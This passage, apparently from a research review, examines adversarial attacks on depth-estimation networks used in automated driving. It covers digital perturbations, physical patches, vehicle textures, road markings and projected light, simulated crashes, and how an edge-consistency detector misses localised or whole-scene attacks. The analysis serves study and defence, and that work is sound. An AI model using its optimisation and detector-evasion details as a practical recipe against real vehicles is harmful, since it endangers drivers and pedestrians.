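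Training frequency is harder to assess because it is unclear whether rarity should make an object easier or harder to move. Cars and trees are common in KITTI and easy to move, which might suggest that rarity protects people and signs. But the fridge and the dog, which are extremely rare, vanished from the depth map without any perturbation. If depth estimates for unfamiliar objects are easily disrupted, people should be easier to move than cars, but they are harder.

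When Wong and colleagues rescaled whole scenes and sorted the remaining error into 5 m bins, most of it lay around 10 m. Classes that often appear at that distance could therefore have higher errors simply because of their distance. An object twice as far away also covers a quarter as many pixels.

The remaining possible explanation is class knowledge, but the attack results don't require it. The most natural form would be knowledge of typical sizes. Moving a pedestrian 10 per cent closer without changing the image implies a height of 1.53 m instead of 1.70 m, so a network that relied on the usual height of people might be harder to fool in this way. But cars also come in a narrow range of sizes, and their estimated depth was easy to change. Monodepth's estimates also didn't depend on the size of pasted cars. Some other form of class knowledge may still play a part.

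In several of the removal pictures, cyclists and pedestrians disappeared from the depth map completely, which is a much larger change than 10 per cent. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that depth estimates for people are especially resistant to attack. Removal may be easier than a 10 per cent shift because the background can fill the gap once the outline is erased, while the shift requires a precise new depth that matches nothing nearby. That would support the idea that networks group parts of an image by their edges. However, Wong and colleagues picked the pictures by hand, so the pictures may show only the people who were easiest to remove.

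### What a matched comparison would need

To isolate the effect of class, an experiment would have to hold the other factors constant, and van Dijk and de Croon's pasting method offers a way to do this. Since Monodepth's distance estimate barely responded to size, one could shrink a car until it covered as many pixels as a pedestrian and paste it at the same ground contact point. If Monodepth2 behaves the same way, both objects would start at nearly the same predicted depth. A plain cut-out with the pedestrian's exact outline would provide a third case, with a shape but no recognisable class. All three would need similar edge contrast with the road and the same kind of shadow.

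The attack's loss should also give the object and its surroundings fixed weights, like the factor Metzen and colleagues used in segmentation, so that a small mask doesn't automatically count for less. The step size should be tuned for each kind of object, and each attack should run until the error stops falling. The results should include the share of the intended shift achieved on the object, the change in depth around it and the size of the perturbation.

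Training frequency needs a separate experiment because it is a property of the network and cannot be changed in a test image. Researchers could train two copies of the same network, one on ordinary street scenes and one on scenes with many more pedestrians, and run the same attacks on both.

An easier first step would be to report the error for each object in the existing 200 KITTI images, along with its area, outline length, distance and contrast. This would show how much of the difference between classes remains after allowing for those factors. There may be too few pedestrians for a firm answer, but this analysis would at least replace a comparison of class averages.

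### Whether the findings hold for newer networks

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the pasted-car experiment on Depth Anything or other recent depth networks, so it is unknown whether they also rely more on position than size for objects on the road. Recent work covers related questions, and some of the dependence on a fixed camera remains.

Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, rotated the images of five benchmarks, including KITTI, and measured the loss of accuracy. The average relative error of Depth Anything V2 rose from 0.096 on upright images to 0.109 for random rotations of up to 15 degrees and 0.127 for rotations of up to 90 degrees. The error of Marigold, which adapts an image-generating model to depth, rose from 0.130 to 0.200. They attribute the loss of accuracy to training photographs that are nearly all level. Rotation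 also changes the effective resolution, but accuracy still fell when they cropped the images to compensate.

Newer networks still depend on the image orientation they learned, although the effect on Depth Anything V2 is modest, and this dependence can largely be avoided. Tang and colleagues trained a similar network on rotated images, with extra tasks such as judging whether an object is partly hidden, and added a step that levels each image first. The network's error was 0.099 on upright images and 0.106 across the full range of rotations they tested, which did not include upside-down images. They also did not measure whether the predicted road turns by less than the true angle, as it did in Monodepth.

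*CHARM3R* (2025) reports a similar result for camera height in detectors that place a three-dimensional box around each car in a single image. Detectors that predict depth directly underestimate it when the camera is higher than in training and overestimate it when the camera is lower. The contact rule gives errors in the same direction. With the camera at 2 m, a car at 20 m meets the road 72 pixels below the horizon, and a network that still assumes 1.65 m would place it at 16.5 m. The *CHARM3R* results do not cover networks that produce full depth maps.

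Digital zoom tests whether networks use familiar objects to set the scale of a scene. Enlarging the middle of a photograph doesn't bring anything closer, but *Zoom In, Scale Out* (2026) reports that many networks that predict depth in metres respond as if it did. At threefold zoom, the large version of Depth Anything V2 predicted less than half the original depth, and the smaller versions did worse. Two other networks kept the depth almost constant when they received the true camera settings. The paper argues that if familiar objects set the scale, their predicted depth should change less than that of walls and roads. It changed slightly more, and the change was nearly uniform across the image.

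That is evidence against familiar objects having a special role in setting the scale, but it doesn't show whether the network estimates distance from an object's size or its position. Zooming enlarges both a car's height in the image and the gap between its tyres and the horizon. A network that assumes a fixed focal length would therefore reduce its estimate of the car's distance by the same factor using either cue.

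Even without an attack, depth networks seem to estimate overall scale less reliably than the relative depths within a scene. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) finds that their remaining errors come mostly from scale, and that larger models improve mainly by estimating it better. This may help explain why attackers found it easier to rescale a whole street than to move one class relative to its surroundings, although the attacks targeted older networks.

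### Object information inside newer networks

Other studies look for information inside the networks. They usually train a probe, a small network that predicts some property from the features of a larger network, whose weights stay fixed. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) probed 20 vision models for six cues that people use to judge depth. One probe was trained to find the horizon line, and another to predict which of two objects was larger in reality, using scenes from KITTI and from indoor datasets. The study also tested how well the models' features could be used to classify images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

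| Features from | Horizon line | Larger object | ImageNet category |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 79.1% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| Depth Anything V2 | 83.7% | 83.5% | 68.7% |
| MiDaS | 71.0% | 77.7% | 42.8% |

Depth Anything V2 had the best average over the six cues. It started from DINOv2, a general image model trained without labels. MiDaS is an older depth network.

The last column is direct evidence that a modern depth network contains information about classes. Training for depth reduced this information but kept most of it. The same training improved the horizon score by almost five points and did not change the size score. This is consistent with depth training rewarding position more than size, but the comparison involves only one pair of models, and the size score may already have been close to the probe's limit.

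Finding information in a network's features with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it to estimate depth. Across the 20 models, the scores for the cues were related to accuracy in depth estimation, but only weakly to accuracy in classification. To test whether a network uses the information that distinguishes cars from other objects, one would remove it from the features and check whether the predicted depth of cars changed.

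*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) finds that the features of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 link image patches that belong to the same object, but that the link weakens with distance across the image. It also reports a separate effect for patches of the same class. If a depth network's object links weaken in the same way, its features could link all of a small, distant car but only loosely link the two ends of a nearby truck. The network should then respond differently to the half-car attack depending on how far the car is from the camera.

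The order in which information appears in a network is also consistent with a role for edges. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) finds that, in a vision transformer trained to classify images, boundary information peaks at layer 5 and depth information at layer 8. Both decline in the twelfth and last layer, which specialises in distinguishing classes. This order does not show that the later features depend on the earlier ones. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) sorted the depth-related features of DINO models by their response to five image changes, such as suppressing shadows, removing fine detail and distorting perspective. The features fell into three clusters, and many responded to several changes. None of the changes altered an object's identity while keeping its geometry, so the clusters do not show whether class affects these features.

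Studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, offer a ready design for a modern version of the pasted-car test. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) finds that many of these models use height in the image as a shortcut for distance, and that some also make more mistakes when the farther of two objects looks larger. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses rendered scenes in which depth, size and vertical position can vary independently, and measures size and vertical position from the finished image. Running Depth Anything V2 on such scenes would show how much each cue contributes to its depth map. Adding a masked attack on the same objects would show whether those whose estimated depth depends most on their ground contact point are also the easiest to shift in depth.

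## Attacks placed on real objects and roads

A physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera, not the image data. The pattern has to be strong enough to survive printing, shadows and camera noise, so people can usually see it. It can only go on surfaces the attacker can reach, and it has to work from many distances and angles.

An attack placed on a real object or road changes only the pixels where the altered surface appears, and this region moves and changes size in the image as the camera approaches. The resulting depth errors could still affect the patch alone, the whole object that carries it, or an object elsewhere in the scene.

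Cheng, Liang and colleagues put a patch on the back of a car in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022). The patch in *SSAP* is also placed on the object, while Zheng and colleagues covered a vehicle's whole surface with a texture. In *Beware of Road Markings* (2024), Liu, Wu and colleagues changed the road in front of the obstacle instead of the obstacle itself. In *π-Jack* (2024), Zheng, Hu and colleagues looked for places where an ordinary roadside object would mislead the network, without computing a pattern. Kusakabe and colleagues used projected light.

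| What the attacker changes | Depth networks | Most realistic test | Change in predicted depth in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on an obstacle (Cheng and colleagues) | Monodepth2, DepthHints, Manydepth | Real car on three routes | 7.8 m |
| Patch on an obstacle (*SSAP*) | The same three and MIMDepth, a transformer | Patch inserted into dataset images | 0.53–0.59 on a disparity scale from 0 to 1 |
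| Whole surface of a vehicle (Zheng and colleagues) | The same three and Robustdepth | 1:24 model cars | 10.2–10.7 m |
| Marking on the road (Liu and colleagues) | The same three and five transformers | 1:50 printed road and model car | 109% farther |
| Ordinary object by the road (*π-Jack*) | The same three | 200 real scenes | 10.1 m |
| Light on an object (Kusakabe and colleagues) | An indoor network from 2016, Depth Anything V2 | 1:12 indoor scene | Parts of objects vanish; no figure in metres |

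The figures in metres are averages over the target object. They compare the network's predictions with and without the attack, so they don't measure how far the prediction is from the true distance. The range of networks is also narrower than it appears in the table, because Monodepth2, DepthHints and Manydepth come from overlapping groups of researchers, and both tests with model cars used only Monodepth2.

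### One pattern for many images

Attackers make a pattern robust by optimising it over many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. The program picks a random street scene and a random change t in size, angle or brightness, inserts the altered object, runs the depth network and calculates the loss. It then adjusts the pattern p to reduce the average loss over many such draws. For the patch of Cheng and colleagues, the part of the loss that concerns depth is

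average over scenes and t of [ average over the object of 1 / f(x)² ]

where f(x) is the predicted depth in the altered image. The loss has no target depth map. It simply falls as the object appears farther away, and it falls fastest at the start, since doubling the predicted distance from 7 m to 14 m removes three-quarters of it. It also ignores every pixel outside the object. Wong and colleagues penalised changes to the background, but nothing in this loss discourages them.

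Including the random changes strengthened the attack, raising the average error between 7 m and 35 m by about 41 per cent. The error stayed above 3 m throughout that range and was largest close to the car. Some decline with distance was inevitable, because a patch on a ninth of the car's rear covers about 730 pixels at 7 m at Monodepth2's resolution but only about 30 at 35 m.

A flat patch is also hard to see from the side, so Zheng and colleagues covered the whole vehicle. They optimised the texture in the driving simulator CARLA, with cameras all around the car at distances of 3 to 15 m. The average error on Monodepth2 was 12.8 m. It exceeded 20 m between 60 and 120 degrees and between 230 and 300 degrees, presumably the two sides of the car, which a vehicle following behind doesn't see. Most of the attacks they compared worked well within 9 m and weakened beyond that. They list two unsolved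 cases, angles where little of the texture is visible and cars with complex shapes.

Weather affected the error less than distance did. The error was 3.9 per cent lower in sunshine and 3.4 per cent lower in rain than in cloudy conditions. It was higher in fog, but Monodepth2 also does worse in fog without any attack, so the texture did not cause all of that increase.

A pattern that is robust in simulation may not work on a real surface. Kusakabe and colleagues computed a light pattern that made the right half of a locker vanish from the depth map in simulation, but the error was much smaller when they projected it onto the physical model locker. They got better results by testing each candidate pattern on the real scene, so that the measurements included the effects of the projector, room light and camera noise. The search needed only the network's depth maps, not its gradients. For Depth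 Anything V2, it took more than 50,000 trials with the camera and object fixed in place, which isn't feasible in traffic.

### From the patch to the whole object

Cheng and colleagues' patch covered about 11 per cent of the car's rear. In 100 KITTI scenes with the car inserted 7 m from the camera, the patch shifted Monodepth2's depth prediction by at least 10 m at 65 per cent of the car's pixels, an area about six times the size of the patch.

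Most of that spread came from the choice of loss. Yamanaka and colleagues had used a loss that included only the depth under the patch, and the resulting errors stayed around it. With a similar loss and a fixed patch position, the estimated depth of 23 per cent of the car's pixels shifted by 10 m or more. Extending the loss to the whole car, with the patch in the same position, raised the share to 52 per cent, and optimising the position as well raised it to 65 per cent. Some of the earlier evidence that patches act locally therefore reflects the loss used in those attacks.

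The figure of 99 per cent in *SSAP* looks far better, but its threshold is much easier to meet than the 10 m required in the other study. The paper rescales each disparity map so that the farthest point is 0 and the nearest is 1, and it counts a pixel as affected if its value changes by more than 0.1. If the nearest point in a scene is 5 m away and the farthest is 100 m, a car with a value of 0.8 is about 6.2 m away, and changing its estimated distance to 7 m is enough to pass the threshold.

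The same scale undermines the paper's one example in metres. The paper treats an average change of 0.59 as a 59 per cent increase in distance, so a car at 90 m appears to be at 143.1 m. In the scene just described, a car at 90 m has a value of about 0.006, which can't fall by 0.59. A fall of that size could make the nearer car appear to be at about 20 m instead of 6.2 m, which is a serious error, but the calculation depends on the nearest and farthest points in each image.

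*SSAP* also directly compares three patches on Monodepth2. Its own patch affected 99 per cent of the object, compared with 47 per cent for the patch of Cheng and colleagues and 26 per cent for that of Yamanaka and colleagues. The paper describes Cheng and colleagues' patch as optimised for an object at a fixed distance, but their original method varied the object's size. If the reproduction omitted that step, it would have understated their attack. All these tests inserted patches into existing images, so they don't show how the patches would perform once printed.

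Zheng and colleagues covered a whole vehicle with an adversarial texture, but the effect was no more complete by the 10 m standard. The texture shifted 50 per cent of the pixels by that much on Monodepth2, 25 per cent on Manydepth and 3 per cent on Robustdepth, a network trained on simulated bad weather. Their test was harder, though, because it included views from every side. A control texture of random colours changed Monodepth2's estimate by 3.1 m, about a quarter of the adversarial texture's effect, so an unusual paint job is enough to cause some error.

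Pedestrians don't look especially resistant in these experiments, although they did in the digital attacks of Wong and colleagues. Road markings shifted pedestrians more than cars on all eight networks. Patches shifted pedestrians less than cars on Monodepth2 (14.1 m against 16.8 m) but more on Manydepth (10.2 m against 6.3 m). Textures on Monodepth2 also shifted pedestrians less than cars. The digital attacks had to hit a precise depth, and their loss set a pedestrian's few pixels against an entire background. The physical attacks have neither constraint, so the earlier ranking may reflect the task more than the class.

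The effect of these attacks outside the object is largely unknown, because Cheng and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues and *SSAP* all compute their errors inside the object's mask or bounding box. Their results show that a pattern can affect most of an object, but they can't show that it affects only that object.

### Objects that nobody has touched

Liu and colleagues separated the two regions completely. They calculated how strongly each pixel influences the predicted depth of a chosen object, using the absolute value of each gradient. In all eight networks, the road near the object had a strong influence, even when there was a gap between them. They then optimised a pattern that looks like a road marking and tested it with pictures of cars, pedestrians and roadblocks inserted about 12 m away.

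The attack raised the obstacles' average predicted depth by between 31 per cent (MiDaS) and 449 per cent (DPT) without altering the obstacles' own pixels. Depending on the network, the predicted depth of between 83 and almost 100 per cent of an obstacle's pixels changed by at least 14 per cent. The loss also penalised changes to the depth of the marked road, because the attack aims to keep that depth constant while changing the depth of the obstacles. Ordinary patch attacks change the depth of the surface they sit on.

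The average increase over all eight networks was 151 per cent, which Liu and colleagues equate to a car at 12 m appearing to be at 30 m. Without DPT, the average is 108 per cent. The conversion to metres also holds only if a network's output is proportional to distance. MiDaS's output has an undetermined scale and offset, so the ratio of two of its outputs isn't a ratio of distances.

The marking isn't class-specific, since it is meant to affect whatever stands in front of it. How well this works depends on the network. A marking optimised only with pedestrians raised the predicted depth of cars by 131 per cent on Monodepth2 but by 6 per cent on GLPN.

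Liu and colleagues also optimised patches of similar size beside and above the obstacle and compared them with the marking, again on Monodepth2. This test resembles the billboard case that Wong and colleagues had wondered about.

| Obstacle | Patch above it | Patch beside it | Marking on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 27% | 21% | 243% |
| Car | 41% | 29% | 187% |
| Roadblock | 51% | 43% | 316% |

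A patch beside the lane would make a car at 12 m appear to be at about 15.5 m, a real effect but far from making the car disappear. Nearness alone doesn't explain why placing the patch on the road worked better, because the other two patches were also close to the obstacle. The result fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding that Monodepth locates a car by its ground contact point. When Liu and colleagues moved obstacles up to 20 pixels away from the marking, the effect weakened on MiDaS and Depth Anything but held up on GLPN. This resembles the guard-band test that depth estimation has lacked. However, 20 pixels is a small gap, and moving an obstacle up the image also moves its contact point.

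The attack in *π-Jack* exploits a similar dependence on the surroundings. Its black-box search tries an object in different positions in a simulated copy of the scene and keeps the position that changes the target's predicted depth the most. In composite images based on 500 KITTI scenes, the average change was 14.8 m. The median change was about 20 m for trees, 17 m for buildings, 11 m for vehicles and 10 m for traffic signs. In the 200 real scenes, recorded at test sites and on closed roads, the average was 10.1 m.

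These averages may include correct changes in depth. The formula compares the two depth maps at every pixel of the target's original area, and some of the placed objects cover part of the target. If an object 10 m away hides a tenth of a tree 60 m away, a perfectly accurate depth map would change by an average of 5 m over the tree's area. Leaving out the covered pixels would remove this problem. Comparing the results with random placements of the same object would show how much the search adds.

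The attacker also has little control over the result. The search rewards any change in the target's estimated depth, so the target may appear nearer or farther, and Zheng, Hu and colleagues describe changes elsewhere in the depth map as unintended. The attack is therefore neither class-specific nor instance-specific by the definitions used here, even though the attacker chooses one target. Because it does not rely on a finely tuned pattern, it transfers to other models with little loss. Scenes designed for Monodepth2 lost only about 2 m of their effect on DepthHints and 3 m on Manydepth.

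### Metres in a scale model

The distances in the model-car results aren't real metres. A 1:24 model of a Tesla Model Y is about 20 cm long, but a network trained on streets estimates its distance roughly as if it were a full-size car. The error of just over 10 m that Zheng and colleagues report therefore corresponds to about 40 cm of actual distance. They took 300 photographs with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The phone's focal length differs from that of the KITTI cameras, which also shifts the scale.

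These tests show that the patterns survive printing, real lighting and a real lens. In the photographs, the estimated depth changed even for parts of the car that the texture didn't cover. But tests with a scale model on a table leave out vibration, motion blur, dirt and most of the distance over which a driver would approach. In the 1:50 road scene of Liu and colleagues, the camera's distance varied by 6 cm, or 3 m at full size.

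Kusakabe and colleagues use a score rather than metres to measure how much of an object remains in the depth map. It runs from 1 for an unchanged object to 0 for one that has merged with the background. The locker scored 0.31 with Depth Anything V2, so its estimated surface had moved about two-thirds of the way to the wall, with the edges still visible. With the older network, a sofa vanished except for an armrest that the light didn't reach, while only the left half of a gas stove disappeared. Projected light can brighten a surface but not darken it, and the researchers list the pattern's visibility as a drawback.

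### When there are two cameras

A stereo network doesn't need to rely on the usual size of cars or where they meet the road, because it matches points between the left and right images and gets distance from their disparity. To make a car at 14 m appear 21 m away with the cameras from the earlier example, an attacker has to make the network match points 18 pixels apart, even though the correct matches, 27 pixels apart, are visible in both images.

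Fooling a stereo network is harder than fooling a single-camera network, but it is possible because a stereo network must still match points between the two images. Plain or repetitive surfaces have always been difficult for stereo methods, since several shifts fit them about equally well. A texture painted on a car can exploit this ambiguity and remain geometrically consistent, because it is fixed to the car and appears in the correct position in both images.

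*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* tests textures that cover a whole vehicle. It renders the vehicle separately for each camera, whereas earlier stereo attacks pasted a flat patch into both images with a sideways shift. The attack aims to give the lower part of the vehicle the depth of the nearby road and the upper part the depth of the more distant background. On five stereo networks, the paper's blending error, which is lower when the vehicle matches its surroundings better, fell from 0.57–0.79 for an ordinary vehicle to 0.06–0.08. With two earlier stereo patches, the error was 0.41–0.61.

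In the paper's example from the CARLA simulator, the texture Zheng and colleagues designed for single-camera networks didn't hide the vehicle from a stereo network. A second camera can therefore stop an attack that wasn't made for it, but an attacker who optimises for both cameras can still succeed. The errors are not in metres, so they don't show whether stereo networks are more or less vulnerable than single-camera ones.

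### From a false depth map to a vehicle in traffic

Cheng and colleagues ran the most realistic test of a computed pattern. They recorded a real car on three routes, for about four minutes with the patch and four without, and analysed five frames per second. The average depth error was 7.8 m with the patch and 0.6 m without it. With the patch, the average for each route ranged from 6.7 to 8.9 m, and the routes included different lighting, straight driving and turns. How they obtained the reference distance is unclear, because their formula compares the same image with and without the patch, and recording a moving car does not produce such pairs.

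They also converted the depth maps into three-dimensional points and ran PointPillars, a detector designed for laser scans, on them. It found the car in 90.7 per cent of the frames without the patch and 5.2 per cent of those with it. A depth error can therefore cause a later stage of processing to miss an object. However, the detector received only points derived from the false depth map. The car was still plainly visible in the camera image, so a vehicle that also ran an image-based detector would have had another chance to find it.

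The effect lasted through most of the video, which answers one objection to the digital attacks, that each perturbation worked on only a single image. The car still reappeared in 66 of the 1,278 frames, or about once every four seconds on average. Tracking software that keeps a car in memory between detections might continue to track it, but software that requires several detections in a row would discard it.

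Using several frames to estimate depth may also help. Manydepth, which can do this, had errors between 37 and 53 per cent of Monodepth2's in the main simulated tests of vehicle patches, vehicle textures and road markings. In *SSAP*, the two networks' errors were almost the same. The networks also differ in other ways, and tests on separate still scenes can't show what motion contributes.

Access to the network is another obstacle. Designing the patches, the vehicle texture and the road marking requires the network's gradients. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker could rent a car of the same model and reverse-engineer its software. The attacker would need to do this because, in their tests, markings computed for one network had practically no effect on others, even with three methods designed to improve transfer. The attacks using placed objects and projected light require only the depth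 map, but a production car doesn't normally display that either.

Several of these papers state that Tesla uses monocular depth estimation in its cars. Liu and colleagues support this with Tesla material and a 2021 news report about a hacker who displayed the output of the company's depth network. This is better evidence than a presentation about research, but it concerns five-year-old software and doesn't show how the car used the depth map. None of the six studies attacked a production vehicle's depth system or included radar or a laser scanner in its depth tests, though either sensor would measure the distance to a patched car directly.

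The stereo study, *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, reports that its textures caused missed obstacles and faulty path planning in a full perception system for automated driving. Of the six single-camera studies, only *π-Jack* examines how the depth error affects driving decisions. Zheng, Hu and colleagues ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated district of Tokyo. Without other traffic, the attack led to improper lane changes in 63 per cent of cases and abrupt braking in 55 per cent, and in 24 per cent the vehicle left its course and hit something. With traffic, it collided with vehicles or pedestrians in 42 per cent of cases. All these rates were zero without the attack. In one example, the system judged a distant truck to be at the roadside and changed lanes to avoid it.

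The simulated car used BEVDet, a detector that finds objects in camera images and estimates their depth internally, rather than Monodepth2 or the other two networks from the depth experiments. The results therefore suggest that the problem extends beyond systems that output a depth map. However, a new object near the road can make a cautious planner brake or change lanes even when every distance is correct. If the runs without the attack contained no added object, the difference between them and the attacked runs includes that normal reaction as well as the effect of the false depth. Repeating the simulation with the same object in a harmless position, and again with the correct depths supplied to the planner, would separate the two effects.

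## Whether localised attacks are harder to detect

Anyone can see a patch, a painted texture or a road marking. A bounded perturbation is nearly invisible, and if it moves only one car, most of the depth map stays correct as well. Such an attack sounds especially hard to detect, but "detect" can mean four different things:

- A person notices that the image has changed.
- A program computes a statistic from the image, or from the network's response to it, and flags unusual values.
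- A consistency check compares outputs that should agree, such as the depth map and a segmentation of the same image.
- Another sensor, such as a laser scanner, contradicts the predicted distance.

The same attack can evade one detection method but not another. A person can see changes only in the perturbed region of the image, while laser scanner measurements can expose depth errors only in the affected region. Statistical tests and consistency checks may respond to both.

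### What the visibility study tested

In the visibility study described at the beginning, Wong and colleagues found that people spotted about one in 20 perturbed images. The study used only whole-scene attacks at the largest bound.

The perturbations were hard to see, but Wong and colleagues don't report how often people called two identical images different. If that also happened about once in 20 pairs, the participants were guessing.

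The same bound as in the study limits how much a class-specific perturbation can change each pixel value, but most of the change is concentrated around the chosen object. That could make the perturbation easier to notice, because one area differs from its surroundings, or harder, because most of the image is nearly unchanged. Nobody has tested which is the case. The difference would matter little in traffic, since a driver has no original image to compare with.

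### Three premises about automatic detection

The argument that localised attacks evade automatic detectors has three premises: the attack leaves most of the depth map intact, the false map still looks like a possible street, and a score averaged over the whole image dilutes the error.

The attacker's target map satisfies the first premise by design, but the evidence that real attacks achieve it is mostly visual. Guo and colleagues report that their backdoors changed the target regions "without affecting depth estimation in other areas", and support this with example images. The papers on the class-specific and instance-specific attacks discussed earlier also report no measurements of changes outside the target.

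Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) note in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* that a segmentation attack that deletes only the cars or pedestrians leaves most of the output unchanged. Similarly, a depth map with one truck missing is plausible on its own, but not alongside a camera image that still shows the truck. This plausibility therefore helps an attacker only against detectors that use the depth map alone.

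The dilution works as it does for the ARE. If an object fills 2 per cent of the image and its predicted depth changes by 10 per cent, the average change over the image is

0.02 × 10% = 0.2%

while moving the whole scene by 10 per cent changes the average by the full 10 per cent. Suppose a detector knew roughly what the average should be, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 1 per cent, and set its threshold so that 5 per cent of clean images caused a false alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it would catch the whole-scene attack practically every time. It would flag the attack on one object in about 7 per cent of images, hardly more often than it flags clean ones.

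A large local error can dominate an image-wide score if the score squares each error before averaging. Zhang and colleagues used such a score, the root mean square error, to measure their whole-image attacks. Suppose a network's error by this measure is normally 4.2 m, and a car at 20 m fills 2 per cent of the image. An attack that shifts the car's estimated distance to 22 m raises the error to only about 4.21 m, but one that shifts it to 80 m raises the error to about 9.5 m.

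These examples assume that the detector has correct distances for comparison, and a car with only one camera has none. A practical detector has to look for some other sign of an attack.

### A detector that compares edges

Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, built a detector for a network that predicts depth and segmentation from the same image. Objects usually have an outline in the image, a jump in depth and a change of class in the same place, so a perturbation that disturbs the outputs should make these edges disagree. The detector works as follows:

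1. Find the image edges by taking the difference between neighbouring pixels, averaged over the three colours.
2. Find the depth edges by taking the inverse of each depth, dividing it by the average inverse depth of the whole image, and taking the difference between neighbours.
3. Mark a segmentation edge wherever two neighbouring pixels belong to different classes.
4. Compare each pair of edge maps (image with depth, image with segmentation, depth with segmentation) using structural similarity, a measure that compares patterns in small windows. Averaging over the windows gives one score per pair.
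5. Mark a pair as suspicious if its score is below a threshold. The thresholds come from clean images and allow false alarms on 5 per cent of them.
6. Raise the alarm if at least two of the three pairs are suspicious.

Even on clean KITTI images the scores are fairly low, averaging 0.21 for image and segmentation, 0.36 for image and depth, and 0.44 for depth and segmentation. Shadows and road markings, for example, have edges in the image but none in the depth map. Klingner and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards matching edges. This raised the average detection rate on KITTI from 53 to 59 per cent for the attack they used to compare designs.

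The following table gives the percentage of images flagged. Perturbation strength is the root mean square change per pixel value, apparently in brightness levels out of 255. On that scale, the largest bound used by Wong and colleagues limits strength to about 5.

| Perturbation | KITTI, strength 2 | KITTI, 4 | KITTI, 8 | KITTI, 16 | Cityscapes, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
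| Salt-and-pepper noise | 6 | 6 | 12 | 99 | 11 |
| Single-step attack (FGSM) | 11 | 42 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Iterative attack (BIM) | 7 | 28 | 74 | 98 | 86 |
| Iterative attack (PGD) | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 85 |
| Attack designed to evade detectors (O-PGD) | 9 | 26 | 62 | 99 | 89 |
| PGD against the depth output only | 5 | 16 | 64 | 100 | 75 |
| PGD against both outputs, with a reward for matching edges | 8 | 28 | 77 | 96 | 83 |

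Klingner and colleagues' detector is reliable against strong perturbations, but on KITTI it misses most attacks at strength 4, close to the bound Wong and colleagues use, and does little better than chance at strength 2. Detection is much easier on Cityscapes. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and add that PGD can do a lot of damage at low strengths without being detected.

Most of these results concern attacks on the segmentation. The PGD figures match those the paper gives separately for an attack on segmentation alone, and Klingner and colleagues say they chose that design for their development tests. The detection rate at strength 4 on KITTI fell from 31 to 16 per cent when PGD attacked only the depth output instead. The paper describes the two results as similar, which is true at higher strengths but not at strength 4.

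Gaussian noise changes nearly every pixel a little, while salt-and-pepper noise turns a few scattered pixels black or white. If each salt-and-pepper change is about 128 levels, a strength of 8 requires changing only about 0.4 per cent of the values. On KITTI, the detector flagged 12 per cent of images with salt-and-pepper noise of this strength, compared with 96 per cent for Gaussian noise of the same strength. An image-wide score can therefore dilute a large change confined to a few pixels and miss it, although randomly scattered pixels do not closely resemble an attack on one car.

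A false alarm rate of 5 per cent is also high for driving. The combined network and detector process 20 images per second, so clean video would cause one false alarm per second on average. Software could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but false alarms may also occur in a row, because neighbouring frames look alike.

Klingner and colleagues tested the detector only on noise and untargeted attacks on whole images, not on attacks that move one class or remove one object. They warn that it might perform worse when "perturbations occur only locally" and suggest applying it to parts of the image separately. This warning is about small perturbed regions, but a standard class-specific attack may perturb the whole image while affecting the depth of only one class, and that case is also untested.

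### Why moving the whole scene can be harder to detect

Dividing by the average inverse depth makes the detector's depth edges blind to the simplest whole-scene attack. If every distance in the scene shrinks by 10 per cent, every inverse depth grows by the same factor, and so does their average. The ratio stays exactly the same. The four-pixel row used earlier, with a car in the middle two pixels, shows the effect:

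| Depth map | Distances (m) | Inverse depth ÷ average | Depth edge at the car's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20, 12, 12, 20 | 0.75, 1.25, 1.25, 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Whole row 10% closer | 18, 10.8, 10.8, 18 | 0.75, 1.25, 1.25, 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Car 10% closer | 20, 10.8, 10.8, 20 | 0.70, 1.30, 1.30, 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Car removed | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

A perfect whole-scene attack, such as one that doubles every distance, does not affect the comparison between depth and segmentation unless it also disturbs the segmentation. But removing a car from the depth map erases a depth edge that is still visible in both the image and the segmentation.

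The detector might still flag the whole-scene attack for other reasons. Depth and segmentation share an encoder, so a perturbation computed for one can disturb the other. The perturbation also adds small differences between neighbouring pixels, which count as image edges. At strength 4 on KITTI, the detector flagged Gaussian noise more often than any of the attacks, so it may be responding partly to noise in the image itself.

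Removing a car from the depth map makes it contradict the segmentation, but this may barely change an image-wide score. At Monodepth2's resolution, the back of a car at 20 m measures about 31 by 26 pixels. The 11-pixel-wide windows that touch its outline cover about 1 per cent of the image. If the similarity between depth and segmentation in those windows fell from the average of 0.44 to zero, the score for the whole image would drop only to about 0.436.

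Applying the detector to smaller areas would help, as Klingner and colleagues suggest. In a 64 by 64 pixel tile containing the whole outline, the same loss would lower the score from 0.44 to about 0.31. Whether that is low enough to trigger an alarm depends on how much the scores of clean tiles vary, and they probably vary much more than the scores of whole images.

An attacker could also remove the car from the segmentation, as Metzen and colleagues did with pedestrians. The depth map and segmentation would then agree, and only the image would still show the car's outline. Shadows and markings cause similar mismatches throughout unattacked street images, so this one might not stand out.

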